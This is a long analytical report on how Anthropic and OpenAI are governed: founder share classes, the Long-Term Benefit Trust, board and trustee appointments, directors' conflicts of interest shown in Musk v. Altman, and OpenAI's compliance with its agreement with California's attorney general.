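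### When most founders have left

Class F has no fixed end date. Lichtenberg reports that it disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. A founder can lose their place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The Reuters account of an earlier draft refers to co-founders "or their successors". If successors count, the founders' bloc could last much longer than their careers.

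Until then, the remaining founders keep the same 50.1% as others leave. With five founders left, three can direct the share, and with three left, two can. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the last three, they could control the vote alone. Power now spread among seven people could therefore become concentrated in one family without any change to the documents. Departures from Founder LLC are thus an indicator worth following, even when the person leaving has no board seat.

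Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the three remaining directors without being outvoted. The trust will keep its right to a board majority because Class T does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but this doesn't entirely reassure him, because the trust looks to him like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

The board will also become staggered. Directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, with only one group up for election each year. This slows hostile takeovers. Suppose Class T has disappeared and a buyer controls every vote. With seven directors in groups of two, two and three, the buyer could replace at most three at the first annual meeting and would have to wait another year for a majority. Delaware law normally lets shareholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, so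 the buyer couldn't dismiss the rest at will.

While the trust still elects four directors, staggered terms add little protection for the mission, since investors can't win a majority anyway. They matter mostly as a backup. They could work against the mission if someone who didn't share it acquired the Class T stock, because the new holder's directors would also be harder to remove. According to KSL, the prospectus considers the possibility that someone not bound by Anthropic's mission could acquire that stock. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, which offers some protection, but the new holder could choose the directors who interpret that purpose.

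### Protection from investors, or control by insiders

Anthropic defends the structure by arguing that a company developing dangerous technology must sometimes disappoint its shareholders. The prospectus states that the company's decisions may conflict with its financial interests over the short, medium or long term. It describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and gives examples of restraint, such as limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and not developing image and video generators.

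Those examples show that the founders have sometimes accepted commercial costs, though Anthropic decided against image and video partly to save computing power for other work. They don't show that the founders needed 50.1% of the votes, because Anthropic made these decisions before Class F existed. The stronger argument is that a newly listed company with an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion will probably attract shareholders who know nothing about its mission, and some of them may want to change its leaders.

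Dual-class stock is common among newly public technology companies, and there is little evidence that it hurts their investors. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while single-class ones have trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may exist only because founders of promising companies can demand more votes, and shareholder returns don't measure whether founders protect a mission.

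Anthropic also argues for flexibility. In 2023 it called the trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend the design to others. In the prospectus, it explains the provisions for the end of Class T as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Few people get a new institution right on the first attempt, and trustees nobody could overrule might do serious damage.

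Fried's favourite cautionary example is still Ben & Jerry's. He told Fortune that the members of its independent board "could do whatever they wanted" and that nobody could easily remove them. After one dispute, several American states sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in the company's owner, Unilever. On this view, an override makes Anthropic's trust safer.

But Fried's concern was for investors, and the override Mowshowitz describes belongs to insiders. An investor who thinks the trust is ruining the company can't remove the trust without the founders and employees. The override also doesn't reassure anyone who fears the founders will abandon the mission, because the founders are half of the coalition that can overrule the trust. The arrangement best suits people who trust the founders and staff more than either the trustees or the stock market.

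That may be a reasonable view in 2026. The founders left OpenAI together, have stayed together for more than five years, and have risked more for safety than most people in their position. Still, a mission body is most useful when the people running a company have changed their minds, or have convinced themselves that the mission requires whatever they already wanted to do. If the staff agree with those leaders by then, the trust can delay the leaders but may not be able to stop them.

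Stockholders could already overrule the trust in 2023, so whether the listing was governance drift depends on how easy that failsafe was to use. The trust kept all its seats in November 2026, but it became weaker if founders and employees are easier to unite than the old supermajority of stockholders, and stronger if they are harder to unite. Investors clearly lost power and the founders gained it. The evidence for drift away from the trust is much less clear than at OpenAI, where the non-profit gave up direct management of the whole business.

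### Three years without the text

The trust's critics also complained that they couldn't read its rules. From 2023 to October 2026, outsiders relied on the charter and on summaries by Anthropic and its lawyers. On 7 October 2026, loops called on the company to publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable AI. On 22 October, after executives had started meeting potential investors, the Wall Street Journal reported that the terms were still undisclosed.

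Four days later, Anthropic filed the agreements among 33 exhibits. It had called the trust a central part of its governance for three years, but it published the rules only when it wanted to sell shares to the public. Until then, the public couldn't check whether the trust was as strong as Anthropic suggested, even while the company was using it to distinguish itself from its rivals. A private company is entitled to keep its contracts private, and the secrecy doesn't prove that the terms were bad.

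Later changes should be easier to detect. Listed companies in the United States generally have to report charter amendments within days and must disclose important contracts. But the trust is not a listed company, and loops noted before the listing that it had no duty to make public filings. Outsiders may therefore learn who the trustees are but not how they voted or what they discussed.

### The trust's account of its own work

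Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a public commentary from the trustees on their work. Delaware law requires a PBC to report to its stockholders on its public benefit only every two years, so a yearly public report goes beyond the minimum. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that Anthropic has made significant progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

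The company's assessment fills about 12 pages and the trust's commentary no more than two or three. The assessment's five headings cover technical safety, safety practices and law, democracy and stability, prosperity, and the sharing of AI's benefits. None covers the balance of power between the trust, the board and the founders. This makes sense in a report on what Anthropic has done for the world, but the assessment therefore deals mainly with the company's conduct rather than with who controls it, which is the concern in governance drift.

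A commentary in the company's own publication is also weak evidence of independence, whatever its tone. Trustees who agree with management would praise the company, but trustees who had lost an argument might do the same to keep a good working relationship. Outsiders would learn more from specific disagreements. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter's testimony that his committee had twice requested a delay was useful because it described requests that managers had accepted. Comparable evidence for Anthropic's trust would be that it appointed a director against the founders' wishes, or that its directors postponed a release.

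## Appointment records: who has joined and left the boards since 2023

Only one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 still sits on an OpenAI board, and only one of the five original trustees still belongs to Anthropic's trust. New members can change how a body uses its existing powers. The names and dates are public for nearly every change, but outsiders don't know who proposed each candidate or how the directors and trustees voted.

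### OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's board restarted in November 2023 with three members, and by September 2026 the Foundation's board had 11. The OpenAI Report Card is the source for the ties of Altman, D'Angelo and Taylor in the table, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) is the source for most of the details of the two bankers' appointments. A dash means no prominent tie has come to light, though one may exist.

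| Joined | Person and background | Chosen by | Ties to OpenAI's business | Left, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora | The earlier board | Stake in Cerebras, a supplier | Still serving |
| Nov 2023 | Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of Salesforce | The 2023 settlement | Runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner | Still serving; chairs both boards |
| Nov 2023 | Larry Summers, economist and former US Treasury secretary | The 2023 settlement | – | Nov 2025, after the release of his emails with Jeffrey Epstein |
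| Nov 2023 | Microsoft's observer (no vote) | Microsoft, under the settlement | Microsoft had invested $13 billion | July 2024; Microsoft said the role was no longer necessary |
| Mar 2024 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | The board | Stakes worth over $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI | Still serving |
| Mar 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | The board | – | Still serving |
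| Mar 2024 | Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony | The board | – | Still serving |
| Mar 2024 | Fidji Simo, then chief executive of Instacart | The board | – | 2025, to run OpenAI's applications business |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, retired general and former head of the National Security Agency | The board | – | Still serving |
| Aug 2024 | Zico Kolter, AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University | The board | Co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security firm | Still serving; Foundation only |
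| Jan 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi, head of Global Infrastructure Partners, part of BlackRock | The board | His firm invests in data centres and energy | Still serving |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, founder and head of the digital bank Nubank | The Foundation's board | His bank uses OpenAI's products | Still serving |
| July 2026 | Robin Vince, chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY | The Foundation's board | His bank uses OpenAI's products | Still serving |
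| Sept 2026 | Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | The Foundation's board | Former OpenAI employee | Still serving; Foundation only |

Directors choose new directors, so Altman could vote on everyone who joined after he returned to the board in March 2024, including six of the ten people he now serves with on the Foundation's board. Of those ten, only D'Angelo has voted to dismiss him. Directors may find it harder to dismiss a chief executive who helped give them their seats, though this doesn't prove that Altman picked the board.

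Ogunlesi's independence is hard to judge. A few months before he joined, his firm formed a partnership with Microsoft to finance data centres and power supplies. A stock exchange would probably treat him as independent unless OpenAI's payments to the firm were large. Critics who ask whether a director benefits from the company's growth would disagree, because his firm does better when AI companies build more. His position is much like that of the fictional Ruth Hale, whose fortune depended on selling cooling equipment to the company she supervised.

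After the bankers joined, three of the nine directors on the commercial board came from finance, up from one of seven. Dina calls their arrival the clearest sign so far in OpenAI's governance that a stock market listing is coming, possibly in 2027. Any company about to list might recruit bankers, so their seats on the commercial board are weak evidence of drift.

The two men's seats on the Foundation's board are more informative, because a charity doesn't need bankers on its board for its subsidiary to go public. As Foundation directors, they help decide whether to keep or replace the company's directors, including themselves. Taylor said their experience would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world", which is mainly a reason to put them on the company's board.

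### Microsoft's observer seat

Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, also had an observer seat on OpenAI's board for about eight months. Its observer was Dee Templeton, a vice-president. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made enough progress for the role to be unnecessary. Competition regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining its relationship with OpenAI at the time, which was probably the stronger reason. Apple had reportedly been about to receive a similar seat but didn't take one. OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

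When Microsoft gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, it mostly lost a source of information, and regular meetings with OpenAI may have replaced some of that. It kept its contracts, its claim on profits and its role as OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. An index that counted investors' seats would still show a clear improvement.

### How far OpenAI's two boards overlap

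The appointment record supports the OpenAI Report Card's count, in which Kolter and Christiano are the only Foundation directors who do not sit on both boards. After Summers left, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter sat on both boards. Vélez and Vince joined both, and Christiano joined only the Foundation's. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, or 82%, therefore sit on both boards.

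The share of Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board hardly changed in the year after the conversion. It was 88% (seven of eight) after Summers left, 90% (nine of ten) after the bankers joined, and 82% (nine of eleven) after Christiano joined. But the number of these shared directors rose from seven to nine. The Foundation has two directors who sit only on its own board, and it would need ten to outvote the shared directors if they all stayed.

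The critics behind the scorecard say OpenAI did the bare minimum by appointing Christiano about six weeks before its deadline for a second Foundation-only director. Because OpenAI was facing criticism over the Hugging Face break-in, they also suspect it made the appointment for publicity. The timing shows little about OpenAI's motives, since it had to appoint someone by late October anyway.

OpenAI could have met the deadline by appointing a third banker, but it chose Christiano, a researcher known for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. This is evidence against drift, but only modest evidence, because he has one of 11 votes on the Foundation's board and none on the commercial board.

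### Anthropic's trustees and directors

At Anthropic, changes matter both among the directors and among the trustees, who choose most of the directors. The entries below mainly follow Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's later announcements, and loops, who worked out who elected each director. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and receive pay only for their time.

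| Joined | Person and background | Role | Chosen by | Financial ties | Left, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Trustee (chair) | Anthropic's board | No equity | Still serving |
| 2023 | Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | Trustee | Anthropic's board | No equity | Dec 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
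| 2023 | Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center | Trustee | Anthropic's board | No equity | Apr 2024, to join the US AI Safety Institute |
| 2023 | Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action | Trustee | Anthropic's board | No equity | Jan 2026, end of term |
| 2023 | Zachary Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US | Trustee | Anthropic's board | No equity | Jan 2026, end of term |
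| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security | Trustee | The trustees | No equity | Still serving |
| Jan 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, former California Supreme Court justice | Trustee | The trustees | No equity as a trustee | Aug 2026, to become an Anthropic executive |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Trustee | The trustees | No equity | Still serving |
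| Oct 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, Harvard physicist | Trustee | The trustees | No equity | Still serving |
| 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, co-founders | Directors | Common shareholders | Founders' shares | Still serving |
| 2023 | Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital | Director | Investors | Works for an investor | Still serving in Oct 2026 |
| Before 2024 | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work | Director | Not announced | – | May 2024, to focus on his job |
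| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, co-founder and head of the software company Confluent | Director | The trust | – | May 2026, presumably over a conflict of interest |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | Director | The trust | – | Still serving in Oct 2026 |
| Feb 2026 | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Director | The trust (inferred) | – | Still serving in Oct 2026 |
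| Early 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Director | The trust | – | Still serving in Oct 2026 |

Anthropic didn't say who had chosen Liddell when it announced his appointment, but when Narasimhan joined, it said that the trust's appointees now formed a majority. The board then had seven members, three of whom were the Amodeis and Razavi, so the other four, including Liddell, must have been the trust's choices.

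Razavi was clearly an investor-aligned director, because investors elected her and one of them employs her. Since the listing, however, the founders have had most of the votes for her seat, so if she stays, she will owe it mainly to them while still working for an investor.

The directors the trust chooses may share investors' incentives too. The ban on equity applies to trustees but not to these directors. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares, which aligns their incentives with those of stockholders. If Anthropic pays its directors this way, those the trust chooses also gain when the share price rises.

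### A trust with empty seats

The trust has five seats but has rarely filled them all. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records why Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Their first replacement, Fontaine, arrived in June 2025. Judging by announcement dates, the trust had only three members for about 22 of the 34 months from December 2023 to October 2026. If three trustees decide by majority, two of them can choose a director of one of the world's most valuable companies.

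*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, so one remained. Shah is the only trustee who could have voted on every appointment the trust has made, which probably gives him more influence than the one-year terms suggest.

No trustee has publicly given disagreement as a reason for leaving. Bahl and Robinson both praised Anthropic's leaders in Anthropic's (2026) announcement that their terms had ended. People leaving an organisation tend to praise it, particularly in its own press release.

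Cuéllar's departure raises a harder question about independence, because he went from supervising Anthropic's leaders to working for them in just over six months. He joined the trust in January 2026 and took a job at the company in August. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, reports that he became its first chief global affairs officer while it was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting and was in disputes over export controls. While he was a trustee, Anthropic announced the appointments of Liddell, Narasimhan and Bernanke.

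Nothing shows that Cuéllar was discussing a job while he took part in those decisions. Still, if trustees can expect offers of senior posts, banning them from owning shares protects their independence less than it seems to. Many governments make regulators wait before joining a company they used to supervise, and a similar rule for trustees would reduce the risk.

Less dramatic ties can also make a trustee feel like a colleague. Anthropic says Bernanke will contribute to its economic research as well as serve on the trust. This might give him better information about the company, but it also makes him a participant in its work. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs had helped Harvard's faculty get access to AI models, including Claude. He gave up his advisory role at Harvard less than three weeks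 before his appointment but stayed on a university committee on generative AI, so he may still advise Harvard on products like Anthropic's.

### When the trust filled its majority

The share of directors appointed by the trust rose steadily until May 2026. It was one of four when Kreps joined in May 2024, two of five after Hastings, three of six after Liddell and four of seven after Narasimhan. The trust's appointees became a majority between 13 February 2026, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reported Liddell's appointment, and 18 May, when Palazzolo's organisation chart of the company, *Anthropic*, listed all seven directors.

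The trust reached a board majority about a year before the four-year deadline set in 2023. But its right to a majority could arise before the deadline, and Anthropic's announcements don't include the date it did. If the trust gained the right in early 2026, it acted almost immediately, but if it gained the right in 2024, it left founders and investors in the majority for well over a year longer than necessary.

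A delay would not necessarily be a failure. The right to fill a seat doesn't oblige the trustees to fill it by a certain day, and finding a good director may justify taking a few months. A delay would matter more if the trustees had held back because the company wanted them to, but the appointment record can't show that. Vacancies among the trustees may be a simpler explanation, since only three or four people were available to search for most of this period.

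The prospectus names Daniela Amodei as chair of the board. A chair usually has a large say in what directors discuss and when, so a majority doesn't give the trust's directors control of the agenda.

### What one empty seat did

Kreps left in May 2026, so the trust's appointees had been a majority of the directors in office for at most three and a half months. That left them with three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote, as loops notes.

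Suppose the board votes on delaying a new model by three months, with the trust's directors in favour and the others against. The delay passes four to three if all seven seats are filled. If Kreps's seat is empty, Dario Amodei breaks a three-to-three tie and the company releases the model on schedule.

The tie-break also lets the Amodeis and Razavi pass motions that the trust's three directors oppose. Suppose they want to give a business partner early access to a model, and the trust's directors think this is too dangerous. A tied motion normally fails, so without the tie-break the trust's directors could have stopped the plan. The empty seat therefore took away their power to block decisions as well as their power to make them.

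The vacancy may have weakened the trust's directors less in a vote to dismiss the chief executive than in a vote on a model release. Amodei could not break a tie on his own dismissal because he has a conflict of interest. If he could still cast his ordinary vote, the motion would fail at three to three, but if he had to recuse himself, it would pass by three votes to two, even with the seat empty.

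The directors may not divide into the two camps these examples assume. Hastings could side with Amodei, and Razavi could side with the trust's appointees.

The seat was still empty on 7 October, more than four months after Kreps left. During that time, Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June, according to Kahn, and the founders' new voting shares needed the board's approval before they went to shareholders in September. The trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on the listing, though Amodei's personal interest in the founders' shares might have lost him the tie-breaking vote on those shares. There is no public sign that any of the trust's directors objected.

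The trust kept its right to fill the seat, so this was not governance drift, but it suggests that the trust's effective control depends on how quickly a few part-time trustees can recruit. In August and September, they had to find one director and two more trustees while the company was rewriting its share structure.

It is unclear whether the trust has filled the seat since. The prospectus of 26 October states that the trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which would be true even with a vacancy. Anthropic's *Announcements* mentions no new director in the following two weeks, but a company in the middle of a share sale might disclose an appointment in a filing instead. The trust's formal power is therefore four of seven seats, but its directors held three of the six filled seats on the last date with a clear public account.

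### From AI safety to finance, security and government

Mowshowitz's complaint that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety is partly about its members' expertise. Anthropic's own descriptions of the trustees are the strongest evidence for this complaint. In 2023 the company said they had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic described their combined experience as covering global health, national security, law, policy and economics. The second list omits AI safety, although the prospectus published three months later still named it first among the trustees' intended fields.

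The trustees' careers support a narrower version of the claim. Christiano was the only technical AI safety researcher among the first five, and nobody with a similar background has replaced him. But safety specialists were never a majority, and two of the other original trustees ran global health organisations. National security representation hasn't grown, because Matheny already had experience in that field before Fontaine joined. The new fields are economics and physics, and law was also represented until Cuéllar left.

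The directors fit the claim better. In May 2024 Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy and safety at Open Philanthropy, left the board, and Kreps, a software executive, joined it. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* announced both changes. The trust's next three choices were a former head of Netflix, a head of Novartis, and Liddell, who had managed the finances of Microsoft and General Motors and served as a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. None of the four new directors had built a career in AI safety.

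The company's size is a convincing reason for appointing some of these directors. Liddell joined nine months before the listing, and Bloomberg notes that he had played a key role in taking General Motors public. A listing also requires an audit committee, and few AI safety researchers could sit on one.

The same reply is much weaker for the trustees. They don't audit accounts or manage investors, and Nasdaq has no rule about their qualifications. The trust has had at least one empty seat for nearly all of its existence, so the trustees could have appointed a safety researcher as well as Bernanke and Stubbs. They may have struggled to find one, since many of the best candidates work for AI companies, own shares in them or have joined governments, as Christiano did.

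Anthropic instead explains the wider range of backgrounds by saying that AI will affect much more than technology, including global health, international security and society as a whole. Shah said Fontaine's national security experience would help the company through complex challenges. If AI puts millions of people out of work, an economist who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crisis could be more useful than another machine learning expert.

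Experience in other fields can also be relevant to safety. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, so he has long worked under rules that can keep a profitable product off the market. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, contrary to what most of his field believed. He also belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, and can probably question a technical report more effectively than most directors.

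But trustees choosing directors for a company that may build dangerous models also need some idea of which dangers its managers might be missing. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, trustees who know less about AI safety are more likely to accept what managers propose. Anthropic's founders know a great deal about AI safety, but that doesn't help trustees judge whether the founders are wrong. Outside advisers could supply this knowledge if the trustees have the time and money to use them.

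OpenAI's record fits the claim less well. After Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever left in November 2023, OpenAI's board had no AI safety specialist until Kolter joined in August 2024. It then added people from the military, infrastructure finance and banking, but also Christiano. The Foundation now has two AI safety researchers among its 11 directors, including a former Anthropic trustee. Anthropic's trust has none among the four trustees known in October 2026.

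## Court and regulatory records: conflicts of interest and compliance at OpenAI

Announcements of new directors describe their careers but rarely their investments. Outsiders know about the investments of OpenAI's directors mostly from people and companies that had to disclose them, such as witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit and a chip supplier that wanted to list its shares. These records show that at least three directors have personal ties to companies that do business with OpenAI. No court or regulator appears to have found that any of these directors broke the law.

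Compelled disclosure is useful because a witness under oath risks prosecution for lying, and an opposing lawyer can ask what a vague answer means. Altman testified in May 2026 that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company in which he is a large investor. When Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what that meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. Under that definition, he could still propose a deal and argue for it. Helion's spokesperson, by contrast, told the press only that Altman had recused himself.

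The court records are also biased, because Molo chose documents that would hurt Altman. As a result, the trial produced much more detail about Altman's investments than about anyone else's.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. His claims included unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, an allegation that OpenAI's leaders had misused assets given for a charitable purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he sought up to $150 billion in damages and asked the court to reverse the for-profit conversion and remove Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from their posts. Either the reversal or the removals would have changed who controls OpenAI.

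OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also argued that Musk had supported a conversion, had wanted sole control, and was now trying to damage a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI abandoned its mission.

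Molo made the same point in the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, and said he thought the evidence on charitable trust was strong. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He would first have to get the ruling on the deadline overturned, and if he did, the result would probably be another trial rather than a decision about control.

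### Who gains from OpenAI's contracts

Altman owns no direct equity in OpenAI, but on 12 May Molo showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives their values at the end of 2025, including $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. Altman had also owned shares in Reddit, worth more than $600 million when it went public in 2024, but had sold them by the end of 2025.

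The table covers the four relationships that have drawn the most criticism. The entry for Sierra comes from the OpenAI Report Card.

| Company and deal | Who had an interest | Who approved it for OpenAI | Recusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion: a 2024 agreement on future power, and another in March 2026 | Altman, about a third of the company; Brockman, amount unknown | Unclear | Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" in 2024 |
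| Reddit: a content deal in May 2024, worth $200 million | Altman | The board, by Altman's account | Altman took part in the negotiations but left the final terms to the board |
| Cerebras: a computing contract announced in January 2026 | Altman, $3.2 million; Brockman, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, amounts unknown | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sierra: an OpenAI "Frontier Partner" | Bret Taylor, its chief executive | Unclear | Unclear |

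#### Helion

Altman chaired the board of Helion, a fusion company, from 2015 until March 2026 and invested $375 million in it in 2021. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that a proposed energy agreement with Helion was one reason she doubted Altman's candour, because the company hadn't shown it could produce fusion power at scale. The Mendocino Voice reports that Altman and Brockman's interests were disclosed, so her complaint was not simply that they had hidden them.

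Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the House Oversight Committee (2026) quotes in a letter to him. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value. If Altman owned 30% of Helion, his stake would have risen by nearly $9 billion on paper. Some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the proposal because they feared their messages would end up in court.

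OpenAI dropped the idea after internal opposition, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sensational Chinese summary of American reporting. The article also reports that the investment firm Thrive Capital invested in Helion in June 2026 at a $15.5 billion valuation, which made Altman's stake worth at least $4.1 billion. Thrive is also a major investor in OpenAI.

OpenAI has never bought power from Helion. Altman testified that the 2024 agreement only gave OpenAI the opportunity to do so, that he did not sign it, and that he didn't know the details of the agreement made in March 2026. Helion's spokesperson said Altman had left Helion's board so that the two companies could explore working together.

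All this may meet the usual legal standard, since recusal normally concerns the decision itself. But Altman also testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. Directors who relied on him to identify promising energy companies could have voted without him and still followed his advice, which would have given him what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

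The Reddit deal raised the same problem. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict". Altman answered that the talks came out of mediation over a threatened lawsuit. He said the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it, and that other people were in the room.

#### Cerebras

In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to use 750 megawatts of computing power from Cerebras, an AI chip maker. The deal was worth more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). Later reports put the spending at $20 billion. Dey writes in *OpenAI to Pay Startup Cerebras $20 Billion for Chips, Stake* that it could reach $30 billion over three years and bring OpenAI warrants for up to a tenth of Cerebras. The contract was central to Cerebras's plan to go public.

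The critics' report card groups this deal with Helion as part of a "pattern of self-dealing". Altman's financial interests in the two are hardly comparable, because his Cerebras shares made up only about 0.1% of the holdings disclosed at the trial. Even if their value has grown sixfold since, as 新智元 reports, they would be worth around $19 million.

D'Angelo's shares may matter more because he is supposed to be an independent check on Altman, but the size of his stake is unknown. When OpenAI announced the contract, its commercial board had five directors besides Altman and D'Angelo, none of whom was a known investor in Cerebras. Their informed approval could have protected the deal under section 144 of the Delaware Code, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI sought it.

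EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 non-profit, labour and philanthropic organisations, argues that OpenAI also had to follow California's procedure for self-dealing at charities, set out in section 5233 of the state's Corporations Code. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate the contract. The coalition's legal argument has weaknesses, because the section governs charities incorporated in California, but OpenAI's non-profit is incorporated in Delaware and the customer was presumably the for-profit company.

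#### Sierra and Brockman

Much less is known about Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents. Taylor runs Sierra and chairs both of OpenAI's boards, so he would have a conflict of interest in any decision about the two companies' partnership. The partnership's value is not public, and it would be premature to call it self-dealing without knowing who approved it.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, is not a director, but he disclosed at the trial that his stake in the company is worth nearly $30 billion. That is about 3.5% of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation given in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He also has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund. These financial ties to Altman, the chief executive, bear on whether Brockman can be counted on to challenge him.

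### Has OpenAI kept to the memorandum?

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) allows a better test of compliance than OpenAI's general promises because its terms are numbered and some have dates, but outsiders can confirm compliance with very few of them.

| Condition | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A second Foundation-only director within a year | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 | Met |
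| The Safety and Security Committee can halt releases | Zico Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay | Used, with few details |
| The company supplies the resources the Foundation reasonably needs | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight | Unclear |
| 21 days' notice to California before major changes in control | OpenAI doesn't publish these notices | Unknown |
| Most commercial directors are independent | OpenAI has not explained how it applies the test | Unclear |
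| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Critics question decisions before the Hugging Face break-in | Disputed |
| A public report on the mission every year | The first fell due around the end of October 2026 | Unclear |

According to the report card, OpenAI met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The first half of that verdict is fair to OpenAI, since Christiano joined several weeks before the deadline.

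This condition is oddly worded, however, because it requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the non-profit's board. If "current" meant someone who was a director in October 2025, recruiting Christiano would not have met the condition, and one of the existing directors would have had to leave the commercial board. OpenAI's critics don't read it that way, and Bonta's office has not publicly objected.

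#### Resources for the safety committee

The report card goes further than the memorandum on the committee's resources. It says the Foundation must properly staff and resource the committee, while the memorandum only obliges the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs. A committee with no staff might therefore be ineffective even if no one had broken the memorandum's term. A breach would be easier to show if the Foundation had asked for investigators and the company had refused.

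The Foundation can certainly afford to hire people to help with oversight. Slashdot reports, citing the New York Times, that the Foundation has hired more people this year, but Not For Private Gain found in September that the known hires were for grants and general operations. The Foundation had also not appointed a chief executive by then. If its directors never ask for help with oversight, the memorandum gives the attorney general no obvious way to require them to.

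#### Safety decisions and the Hugging Face break-in

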